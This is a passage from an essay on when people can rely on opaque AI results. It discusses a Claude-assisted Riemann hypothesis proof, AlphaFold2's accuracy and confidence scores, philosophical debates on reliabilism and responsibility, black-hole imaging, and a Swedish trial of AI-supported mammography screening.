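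James McKee of Royal Holloway, University of London, pointed to what mathematicians gained at once. Many published results began with "if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true", and are now theorems, he told New Scientist, as RMF24's *Czy AI pomogła rozwiązać jedną z największych zagadek matematyki?* reports. One example is a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller devised in 1976. It tries a series of small numbers, any of which may expose n as not prime. If the generalised hypothesis holds, it is enough to try the numbers up to 2(ln n)², which is fewer than a million for a 300-digit n. The test now comes with a guarantee, and its users need not know anything about theta lifts. (Mathematicians already had another test with a guarantee, but it is slower.)

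They do need to know exactly what Alpöge and Claude proved. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats every six digits, the longest possible period for a denominator of 7. Emil Artin conjectured that for infinitely many primes p, 1/p likewise repeats only after p − 1 digits. Christopher Hooley proved in 1967 that this follows from a version of the Riemann hypothesis, but that version covers functions outside the Dirichlet family, so the November proof does not imply it.

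The most practical argument for understanding the proof is that someone has to know why it works to extend it to those functions. Alpöge expects the method to reach further with more time. If Claude can do that work too, mathematics may go on producing theorems that nobody can explain, and the case for understanding would depend less on its usefulness. Someone who wanted to know why the primes are spread out as they are would still not be satisfied by learning that a kernel had accepted a proof. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a 2026 statement of mathematicians' values, says that proofs are valued for imparting understanding as well as for certainty.

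The two sides also disagree about what AI companies should do. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe a September 2026 declaration in which more than two dozen Fields medallists said that the companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. Gusev and Bernal Neira share the concern about rushed announcements but do not think that using AI on such problems is itself harmful. They argue that anyone with access to the models can do it, so universities and journals should plan for results to arrive faster than people can review them.

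So far there is little sign that the Riemann proof uses ideas humans can't understand. Tao's first impression was that it draws on the full power of two advanced but well-known areas of mathematics, the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry. The proof seems to be difficult because of how much of this mathematics it uses and how it combines the pieces.

### Shortening the proof

Yu and Jia suggested in 2025 that machine-made proofs might be hard to shorten. Even enormous human proofs have main ideas that a mathematician can summarise, but a machine's proof may have no such structure, and removing any step might break it. Logicians have also proved that some true statements have no short proof within a given system.

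The Riemann proof shrank within five days. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published two shorter versions that prove the same results. One is meant to be readable and has about 300,000 lines. The other has about 76,000, not counting comments and blank lines, which is less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein finished checking the 76,000-line version the next day. By then Alpöge had admitted that he was joking when he said a written proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, and that his code contained a lot of unnecessary material.

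Shortening a proof is a good job for an AI system because the kernel can check each attempt. If Claude removes something essential, the kernel rejects the proof and the researchers keep the previous version, so they don't have to trust Claude's judgement about what to cut.

A shorter proof can also be easier to understand, but making it so takes more than deleting lines. In October an OpenAI model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in a 49-page paper that Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, called horribly written. A few weeks later he said he could summarise the argument in half a page. He could do this because he had worked out which ideas mattered, and checking a proof with a kernel does not identify them.

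This work has only begun for the full hypothesis. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof for mathematicians, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The second version, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long, and a central step still depends on 13 assumptions that the guide does not prove.

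## AlphaFold and scientific results from an opaque predictor

AlphaFold, a program from DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. Checking a prediction requires evidence about the real molecule, whereas a computer can check a proof by logic alone. A protein is a chain of amino acids, smaller molecules of about 20 kinds, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. By 2021 researchers had done it for about 100,000 proteins, but they knew the amino acid sequences of billions. Simulating the forces that fold a chain is too hard for most proteins, and nobody has found a simpler rule. AlphaFold2, the 2020 version, predicts the shape from the sequence, and nobody can say what rule it uses.

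### How AlphaFold2 makes a prediction

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that takes as input a protein's sequence, similar sequences from other organisms and, where they exist, known structures of related proteins. The similar sequences contain clues about the protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one may spoil the fit unless the other changes too, so over evolution they tend to change together.

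The network keeps a table with an entry for each pair of amino acids and updates it in 48 successive blocks. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. The designers built this geometry into the network, which updates each pair's entry using the entries for the other two sides of such triangles. A final stage treats the amino acids as loose pieces, moves them into place, and outputs a position for every atom except hydrogen. The program then feeds this output back into the network and repeats the process.

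DeepMind first trained a network on laboratory structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. It used that network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, then trained the final network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from the archive. The designers know the architecture and every number in the network, but not what principle of folding those numbers encode. They attached an extra output stage to each block, which showed them when the network reached its answer but not why that answer was right. The right shape for one protein appeared within the first few blocks, while for a protein from the COVID-19 virus, the network rearranged the pieces almost until the end.

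### A test against unpublished structures

Every two years, a competition called CASP gives research teams the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have recently found but not yet published. No team can look up the answers or adjust its program to fit them.

In 2020, AlphaFold2's median error for the backbone, the part of the chain that all amino acids share, was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best of the 146 entries. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. For all atoms, including the side chains that differ from one amino acid to another, the median errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms.

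The competition covered only 87 protein domains, which are parts that fold by themselves, so Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold2 on 3,144 chains that were newer than its training data and had no close relatives in it. The median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms. All these figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. On DeepMind's larger set of recent structures, including that 5% raises the median from about 1.5 to 2.3 ångströms. The large errors are therefore concentrated in a small part of each structure, which users need to be able to identify.

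### A confidence score for each amino acid

AlphaFold2 gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, which estimates how accurately it has predicted that part of the protein. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* (2026) explains how this accuracy is measured. For a given atom, researchers take the distances to all nearby atoms in the laboratory structure and calculate what share of them the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The accuracy is the average of the four shares, so shares of 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% give an accuracy of 77.5.

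During training, the laboratory structure is available, so a program can calculate this accuracy. A small network learns to predict it from the main network's final numbers. When AlphaFold2 predicts an unknown structure, the small network's estimate is the confidence score.

Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, explain the usual cut-offs for AlphaFold's confidence score. Above 70, the backbone is generally right, and above 90, most side chains also point the right way. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, measured the errors in each confidence range using crystal structures published over a six-month period.

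| Confidence score | Median error (ångströms) | Share of errors over 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

For comparison, when laboratories crystallise the same protein in two different ways, 5% of the positions differ by more than 2 ångströms.

The scores are well calibrated on average and have a correlation of 0.76 with true accuracy across whole chains. They are a good guide to which parts of a prediction are doubtful, but a high score does not rule out a serious error. In Terwilliger and colleagues' sample, 86% of the amino acids scored above 90. Of these, 10% had errors over 2 ångströms, which made up about two-thirds of all errors that large, so rechecking only the lower-scoring parts would have missed most of them.

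The score does not measure some of these errors because it concerns distances between neighbouring atoms. Two halves of a protein can both score highly even if the angle between them is wrong. AlphaFold2 gives separate estimates for how the parts fit together, which users also have to check.

A low score can mean either that AlphaFold2 failed to find the shape or that that part of the protein has no fixed shape, as is true of perhaps 37% to 50% of the amino acids in human proteins. The score is a good detector of such disorder. If we pick one ordered and one disordered amino acid at random from a standard test set, the ordered one has the higher score about 90% of the time.

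### Where AlphaFold2 misleads

Drugs usually bind to a protein's side chains, so drug design depends heavily on knowing their positions. Terwilliger and colleagues found that 20% of the predicted side chains with scores above 70 differed substantially from the laboratory structure, and 7% clearly conflicted with the experimental data. When they compared two crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%. Clear conflicts were just as common among the amino acids that mattered most, those the laboratories had singled out in their papers (53 of 733, or 7%).

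AlphaFold2 also has no information about a protein's surroundings beyond what its sequence suggests. It was trained to produce the shape most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. This works well when the surroundings are predictable. For example, it has correctly arranged side chains around a zinc ion, even though it does not predict the ion. But many proteins change shape when they bind a drug or a partner. In one protein, two copies of the chain exchange parts, but AlphaFold2 predicted a compact single chain. Its accuracy also falls sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

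Later versions removed some of these limits. AlphaFold-Multimer, released in 2021, predicts how several chains fit together. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also covers DNA, RNA and the small molecules that bind to proteins. It scores each atom rather than each amino acid, but users still apply the cut-offs of 70 and 90, as *Characterization of the Mos10 (Vps60) ESCRT-III complex* (2026) describes. The error rates in the table are for AlphaFold2, so they do not measure how often an AlphaFold 3 prediction with a score above 90 is wrong.

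### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) set out computational reliabilism, a theory of when people may believe the results of an opaque computation. Under this theory, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable computer simulation, even if the believer does not follow the simulation's steps. The paper is about computer simulations and predates AlphaFold2.

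Durán and Formanek adapted this idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. A good cup is more likely to be followed by another if it came from a reliable machine than if a bad machine made it by luck. Goldman did not require people to know that their methods were reliable, but Durán and Formanek ask researchers for reasons to think so, and those reasons must come from reliable methods too. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

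They name four sources of evidence for reliability, and AlphaFold2 does much better on some than on others.

**Verification and validation.** Durán and Formanek consider this the strongest source. Verification checks that a program correctly solves its mathematical model, and validation compares the results with the world. A weather simulation solves known equations, so an engineer can check whether it solves them accurately. AlphaFold2 has no equations of folding to solve, so verification can only show that the code runs the network as intended. Trust in its predictions therefore has to depend almost entirely on validation, and the CASP competition is an unusually good example of it.

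Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025), objects that validation cannot establish AlphaFold's reliability for proteins whose structures nobody knows. But the structures in CASP were also unknown to the teams when they made their predictions. We test a thermometer at known temperatures so that we can use it at unknown ones, and the same reasoning applies to AlphaFold as long as the new proteins resemble the tested ones. This condition is the weak point of the argument, because proteins that laboratories have managed to crystallise are not typical. Only 36% of the amino acids in human proteins score above 90, compared with 86% in Terwilliger and colleagues' sample. Predictions are also most useful for proteins whose structures laboratories can't solve.

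**Robustness.** A result is more believable if quite different models agree on it. Durán and Formanek give the example of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one tracking individuals and the other whole regions. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though one predicted it would infect 5% to 10% more of the population.

DeepMind trained five versions of AlphaFold2, but they share a design and most of their training data, so they may also share mistakes. Jumper and colleagues ran a more informative test by removing two large collections of sequences from the input. Average accuracy fell by about 6 points out of 100. For most proteins it hardly changed, but for a few it fell by more than 20 points. Average accuracy can therefore look robust even when some predictions depend heavily on one source of data.

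Crystallographers often need a roughly correct model before they can interpret their X-ray data. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) describes an attempt to use AlphaFold2's predictions as these starting models for 215 proteins whose structures had required extra experiments. It worked for 208. This is strong evidence because a badly wrong model would normally fail, and the researchers counted the failures. Much of the remaining evidence comes from published discoveries, such as a predicted contact between two proteins that disappeared when researchers altered the predicted site. These are real successes, but we can't calculate a success rate from them because researchers rarely publish predictions that led nowhere.

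Durán and Formanek rank expert knowledge as a weak source for judging reliability, and for AlphaFold2 it is weaker still. Experts can often spot a bad structure because its bonds are bent at unlikely angles. But only 0.2% of the side chains in AlphaFold2's structures had unusual arrangements, compared with 1.5% in laboratory structures, so a wrong prediction may look as convincing as a right one. Experts can contribute more by knowing the protein's surroundings. A biologist who knows that a protein works only when attached to another molecule has a good reason to doubt a prediction that leaves the molecule out.

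### Who can answer for what a network has learned?

Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that reliability is not enough. Scientists constantly use results from colleagues whose work they lack the skill to check, trusting them to have followed the accepted procedures and not to have cheated. A colleague who cheats betrays that trust, which is more serious than the disappointment of a broken instrument.

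On the usual view, scientists can extend this trust to instruments. A biologist who does not understand a microscope trusts the people who do. Koskinen objects that nobody understands an opaque network in this way, because even its developers do not know what it has learned. Her example is a small printed patch of swirling colours that made image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. The researchers who designed the patch could only guess at why it worked so well. In her view, Durán and Formanek describe scientific practice accurately but leave out who is responsible.

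Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. Scientists can rely on the network because researchers have shown by experiment that it is reliable for a given use. They still have to trust the people who ran the tests. This seems right for the proteins that the tests represent. A crystallographer who compared predictions with X-ray data can vouch for that comparison without knowing anything about neural networks.

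However, an engineer who knows why a bridge stands can work out whether it will carry a heavier lorry than any so far, while someone who has only tested it by watching lorries cross can't. Koskinen's argument is therefore strongest for unusual proteins, where there are few test results and no theory to extend them.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, thinks Koskinen's standard for responsibility is too demanding. Parents are usually liable for damage done by their three-year-old, although they do not know what goes on in the child's brain. Scientists do not fully know how their own minds reach conclusions, so if responsibility required full understanding, they could not be responsible for their own work either. Peters proposes that developers are responsible if they can design, monitor and control a system so that it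 follows accepted procedures and works reliably. He also warns that Koskinen's standard could give companies an excuse for their products' faults.

The example of the child shows that people can be liable for what they do not understand, but liability alone is not a reason to believe a result. If the child says there is a fox in the garden, the parents' duty to pay for windows the child breaks is not evidence that the child is right. Monitoring could provide evidence, and Peters's answer would then be close to Ortmann's.

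Koskinen replies to the point about opaque minds that it does not matter how a scientist arrived at an idea, because the scientist must then support it with evidence that others can examine. Peters answers that scientists' stated reasons are often reconstructions too. For AlphaFold2, public test results support the general claim that predictions with high scores are usually right, but evidence specific to one protein has to come from an experiment.

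Zakharova thinks this matters for whether a prediction counts as scientific knowledge. Someone who knows that one lottery ticket in a million wins does not know that their own ticket will lose, and a good success rate does not by itself make an untested prediction knowledge. Zakharova still concludes that AlphaFold produces knowledge, because it has learned principles that support its predictions, and science can possess those principles even if no human can read them. Terwilliger and colleagues prefer to call the predictions very useful hypotheses. A chemist choosing which of 50 proteins to study first can rely on the success rate without settling this question, but one about to spend years on a drug for a single protein has good reason to check its structure.

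### Black holes and the absence of a direct check

Biologists can often check a predicted structure by crystallising the protein, but astronomers cannot travel to a black hole to check an image of it. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) ask whether astronomers could still rely on an opaque program to make the image.

The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world. They are so far apart that they record only scattered fragments of the information needed for an image, and the data are noisy, so many different images fit the same data. To choose among them, astronomers must add assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be, and then check that these assumptions did not produce the result. The work is slow. The first image, released in 2019, used data from 2017, and an image from the 2021 data came out only in 2025. Machine learning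 could speed this up.

Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust such a program only where other methods provide independent checks. Where those checks exist, they see little need to make the program explainable. Robustness, or agreement between methods, then serves much of the purpose that validation serves for AlphaFold2. It is less secure than validation, because methods that share a false assumption can agree on a false image.

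Their main concern is a different black box, the simulations of hot gas around a black hole that astronomers use to interpret what they see. Astronomers do not fully understand why simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy succeed in some respects and fail in others. A program that learned from these simulations could pick up their faults. Explaining how the program worked would not reveal those faults, because it might have learned a faulty simulation perfectly. Most of AlphaFold2's training examples were also computer predictions, but the network that made them had learned from measurements of real proteins, and laboratories can test AlphaFold2's answers against new measurements.

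### Reliable answers without reasons

Even a reliable program might weaken its users' understanding. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that knowing something requires grasping the reasons for believing it, and that a reliable source can pass on correct information without those reasons. People who can easily get correct answers have less incentive to understand them. Their beliefs may be as accurate as before, but these people are less able to justify them, and when many people do this, society produces less understanding. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* adds that scientists who trust AI to overcome their own limits are prone to thinking they understand more than they do.

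Hila's argument about language models is philosophical and does not measure what happens to their users. It applies only partly to AlphaFold. Even before AlphaFold, most biologists took protein structures from crystallographers, much as Hardwig's patient took a diagnosis from a cardiologist, so they had few reasons of their own to lose. The crystallographers did have such reasons, because they could point to the X-ray data behind each part of a structure.

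Testing AlphaFold and its successors also depends on structures determined by experiment, and these are becoming less independent of the program. By January 2023, about 850 entries in the Protein Data Bank came with a paper that used AlphaFold. Using AlphaFold speeds up the work, and the experimental data still limit what a laboratory can conclude. But where the data are unclear, a crystallographer may rely on AlphaFold's prediction. If a later program is tested on that structure, it may score well partly because it agrees with AlphaFold.

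## AI in breast screening and when a doctor should defer to it

Researchers tested AlphaFold by comparing its predictions with measured structures. An AI system that helps doctors needs another kind of test, because even an accurate program may not help patients if doctors ignore it or follow it at the wrong times. In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides which patients get the new method. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can conclude that the method caused the difference without knowing how it works.

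The largest such trial of AI in cancer screening enrolled 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main result.

### How the program sorted the scans

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram and recall her for more tests if they see something suspicious. Half the women in the trial had this double reading.

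For the other half, a neural network called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on the suspicious areas. The program also flagged the 1% of scans it rated riskiest, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the alarm was obviously false. A radiologist made every decision about recall.

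Lång and colleagues reported how the scores related to the cancers found among the first 39,996 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

(The program failed to score the other 306 scans, and radiologists found no cancers in them.)

These figures don't prove that the low-scoring scans were free of cancer. Only one radiologist read each of them, and someone who has just seen a score of 2 may look less carefully. A better test is to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening.

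### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures for cancers found at screening, recalls and readings for the whole trial. The figures for interval cancers come from the two-year follow-up.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
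| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group. False alarms were almost equally common in the two groups, at 14.6 and 14.5 per 1,000 women. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. Lång and colleagues assume a rate of 50 scans an hour, so this would save about 970 hours.

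The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers after adjustment for the slightly different group sizes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) therefore overstates the result by reporting that AI reduced these diagnoses. The trial's designers aimed only to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did, since the interval stops at 18%. Halving the number of readings for most mammograms did not make screening much worse by this measure, and may have made it better.

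The gain in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. The women were randomly assigned to two similar groups, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the AI group over the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light within two years. Some would probably have become dangerous later, and screening is meant to find those early. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

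Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, which gives some reason for optimism. The AI group also had 23 more cancers that were still confined to where they began. Cancers of this kind may never spread, but about half of the extra ones were of the most aggressive grade. Later rounds of screening should help to show whether AI mainly finds cancers sooner. If it does, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time.

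### What the result does not cover

The trial compared two ways of working, so its evidence applies to radiologists who use Transpara, not to Transpara alone. The radiologists, most of them experienced, read all the images at one centre, and the images came from one type of X-ray machine. The trial did not record the women's ethnicity. A hospital with different patients, machines or staff would be relying on the result across a distribution shift. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, made similar points in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), and added that the trial did not measure long-term outcomes.

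Even the same hospital could get different results later. Lång and colleagues let radiologists see the scores, hoping this would make them more alert to high-risk scans and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. They warn that once a program has a reputation for safety, radiologists may start to rely on it too much. The trial could only measure how radiologists behaved while the program was new to them.

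Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, though some of these questions remain unanswered.

### Do doctors need to know how it works?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. Mistaken explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from a breast with cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. They gave up the practice only after trials showed the theory was wrong. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, careful testing matters more than explanation, and that insisting on a simpler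 but less accurate program could lead to avoidable deaths.

One weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a company can change its software overnight, whereas aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago. London partly allows for this by proposing that hospitals use a program only for tasks it has been tested on, and keep checking its accuracy.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite view of high-stakes decisions. She denies that people usually have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. American courts use COMPAS, a secret program that takes more than 130 pieces of information, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted this equally well.

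Rudin also distrusts programs that try to explain a black box after the fact. One such method highlights the parts of a photograph that a network relied on. In a picture of a dog, it highlighted almost the same areas to explain why the picture might show a Siberian husky and why it might show a flute. The marks on a mammogram are similarly limited, since they show a radiologist where to look but not what is wrong there.

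Much of this disagreement is about facts. If a readable program did as well as Transpara in a trial, London's argument would give no reason to prefer the black box. Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of data with meaningful entries, such as age and number of arrests. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks brought major gains with images, but thinks designers can make them partly readable without losing accuracy. For breast screening, somebody would have to show this in a trial.

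London also doubts that being able to read a model always helps. One well-known program predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Doctors who read the model might wrongly conclude that asthma patients needed less care. Rudin could reply that doctors noticed the oddity because they could read the rule. London answers that the program was right about who would die under the care patients usually received, and that nobody should have used it to decide who needed care.

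### What it means to defer

Radiologists often thought a scan was probably harmless when the program rated it among the riskiest 1%. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, the program gave 490 scans this rating. Radiologists recalled 189 of those women, 136 of whom had cancer, and decided against recalling the other 301.

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that you should defer to an expert if, whatever is at stake, you would rather have decisions based on the expert's probabilities than on your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney.

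An older principle, called Reflection, is stricter. It requires you to adopt the expert's exact figure, so that if you learn that the expert thinks cancer is 30% likely, you think so too. Dorst and colleagues replace it with a rule about thresholds. For the single question of whether a scan shows cancer, a doctor who defers to a machine must accept, for every threshold t, that

P( cancer | machine's figure is t or more ) ≥ t, and

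P( cancer | machine's figure is t or less ) ≤ t,

where P is the doctor's own probability. They prove that a general version of this rule is equivalent to their test when the expert is an authority on everything. They leave part of the proof open for experts on limited subjects, but a single yes-or-no question is simple enough to work through with numbers.

In a hypothetical example, a doctor finds 1,000 scans equally hard to judge and gives each a 10% chance of cancer, and 100 of the women do have it. Two machines, A and B, each sort the scans into three groups. A's groups are the same sizes as B's, but A sorts the scans more accurately.

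| Chance of cancer the machine gives | Scans | Cancers with machine A | Cancers with machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 24 |
| 30% | 100 | 22 | 22 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 54 |

Both machines overestimate the risk when they give a 30% chance of cancer, because only 22% of those women have it. Machine A still passes the test, because 92 of the 200 scans to which it gives 30% or more (46%) show cancer. Machine B fails because 3% of the women to whom it gives a 1% chance have cancer.

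Suppose that recalling a woman who has cancer earns g points and recalling one who doesn't loses 1 point. A recall is then worthwhile if the chance of cancer is above 1/(g + 1). The table shows the total score if the doctor decides alone and if the doctor follows each machine's figures.

| Value of finding a cancer (g) | Recall if the chance is above | Doctor alone | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
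| 3 | 25% | 0 | 168 | 104 |
| 19 | 5% | 1,000 | 1,640 | 1,320 |
| 49 | 2% | 4,000 | 4,400 | 3,600 |

In the last row, the doctor recalls all 1,000 women and finds all 100 cancers, with 900 false alarms. Machine A recalls 200 women and finds 92 cancers, which gives 92 × 49 − 108 = 4,400. Machine B also recalls 200 women but misses 24 cancers, and when a missed cancer is this serious, the doctor does better alone. Machine A does at least as well as the doctor for every value of g.

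A doctor who knew machine A's record could do even better. When g is 3, a recall is worthwhile only if the chance of cancer is above 25%, so the doctor could treat the machine's "30%" as 22% and not recall those women. Recalling only the 70% group would score 180 instead of 168. Even when a doctor should defer to a machine over their own first opinion, they may therefore still have something to add.

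### Why average reliability does not settle a disagreement

Machine B would look better than the doctor in many comparisons. Its average squared difference between forecast and outcome, the score used earlier for weather forecasters, is 0.069, compared with 0.090 for the doctor (lower is better). Dorst and colleagues prove that deferring to someone on every question amounts to expecting them to be more accurate by every reasonable measure, and a single average cannot establish that Machine B meets this standard.

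Average accuracy also counts the scans on which doctor and machine agree. Suppose they disagree on 200 of 10,000 scans, and the machine is right on 120 of those. The machine is then more accurate overall. But suppose that in 40 of the 200 cases the doctor knew something that was not in the image, and was right in 30 of those 40. The doctor should then follow the machine only in the other 160.

Radiologists in the trial did have such information. Of the 440 women they recalled despite scores of 1 to 9, 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump. Rudin points out that it is hard to combine outside facts with a black box's output, because the user can't tell how far the output already reflects them. For example, a lump that a woman can feel may already have contributed to the score based on her scan, in which case a doctor who raises the score because of the lump is counting it twice.

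Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this kind of stalemate the reconciliation problem. A doctor who disagrees with a colleague can ask for reasons and may find that one of them overlooked something, but cannot do this with a black box. Computational reliabilism suggests deferring to the doctor or the machine, whichever is more reliable. Hatherley replies that which one is more reliable can depend on the group of patients. A machine might be better than doctors across the whole population but worse for one hospital's patients, or for women with a certain disease, and it is often unclear which group to use when judging reliability for a particular patient.

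When a radiologist and the program disagree, the most relevant evidence is how earlier disagreements of the same kind turned out, so more detailed records would help. Researchers could follow the 301 women whom radiologists did not recall despite the program's highest warning, and count how many later had cancer. If very few did, radiologists would have good reason to keep overruling such warnings in similar cases. But some kinds of disagreement may be too rare to produce a useful record, and doctors would then have to decide without one.

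### When the program changes

Such records are useful only while the program stays the same. Hospitals may need to update a program because their patients or equipment change, and manufacturers may want to improve it. Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when experts cannot say why the new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input.

Suppose the old version is right about 950 scans in 1,000 and the new one about 960. The update may have corrected 30 errors and introduced 20 new ones. A radiologist who had learned to trust the program on scans like those 20 would now be trusting it where it is wrong. Hatherley cites experiments in which people working with a program did much worse after an update, until they had learned its new pattern of errors. If hospitals retrain their copies on their own patients, a doctor who moves between them may also have to learn two patterns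 of error for what appears to be one program.

The usual explanations help little here because they describe only the current version. Developers could explain how versions differ, but Hatherley expects such explanations to be approximate and to give busy doctors even more to read. Developers could also choose updates that keep as many of the old version's correct answers as possible, though this may mean giving up some improvements.

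Hatherley argues that updating an AI system differs from a colleague changing their mind, because a colleague can usually say why and an update can affect millions of decisions at once.

The Swedish researchers plan to keep the trial's scans so they can run new versions on them and compare the scores with what happened to the women. This can quickly catch a version that scores known cancers as low-risk. But the trial also measured how radiologists responded to the scores, and rerunning old scans can't show how they would have responded to new ones. Hospitals elsewhere may depend on the manufacturer's word about new versions. The trial used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, and a later German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used version 1.7.3, which the manufacturer says has the same algorithm.

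### What a patient can ask for

A patient may want reasons even from a system that is usually right. In *Rational Opacity* (United Nations University, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala argues that a decision can be the best one statistically and still be unjust if nobody can explain it, contest it or answer for it.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation provides some rights of this kind. It restricts decisions that are based only on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions, people are generally entitled to have a human review them and to contest them. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

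The EU's Court of Justice explained in February 2025 what that information has to include. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn, in terms they could understand, which personal data the check had used and how. A copy of the formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be.

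The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients. Ordinary software for reading mammograms is not listed, because the Act regulates it as a medical device under separate provisions.

The rules on automated decisions probably don't cover recalls in the Swedish procedure either, because a radiologist makes each one. But the program's score alone determined whether a second radiologist would read a scan. The court ruled in 2023 that a score can count as an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. A woman whose only reader missed her cancer might argue that her score was such a decision, though she would have to show that losing a second reader affected her seriously enough.

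None of these rights requires explaining how a neural network turns an image into a number, and a patient can often contest a result without that explanation. A woman who feels a lump after a normal result gains little from learning how the program calculated a score of 4. It helps her more to know that only one radiologist read her scan, and to have a doctor who can order another test. A defendant can likewise spot a wrong entry on a COMPAS form without seeing the formula. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

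A single explanation would also be of little use to a patient who suspects that a program misses more cancers in women like her. To find out, someone has to compare results across many women, which requires recording the groups they belong to.

In breast screening, a biopsy can show whether an alarm was justified, and later diagnoses reveal some of the cancers that screening missed. When a parole board refuses to release a prisoner, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed another crime. The prisoner can challenge only the facts and the reasoning, so the case for a model that people can read is stronger for parole decisions than for breast screening.

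## Driverless cars and how much a safety record proves

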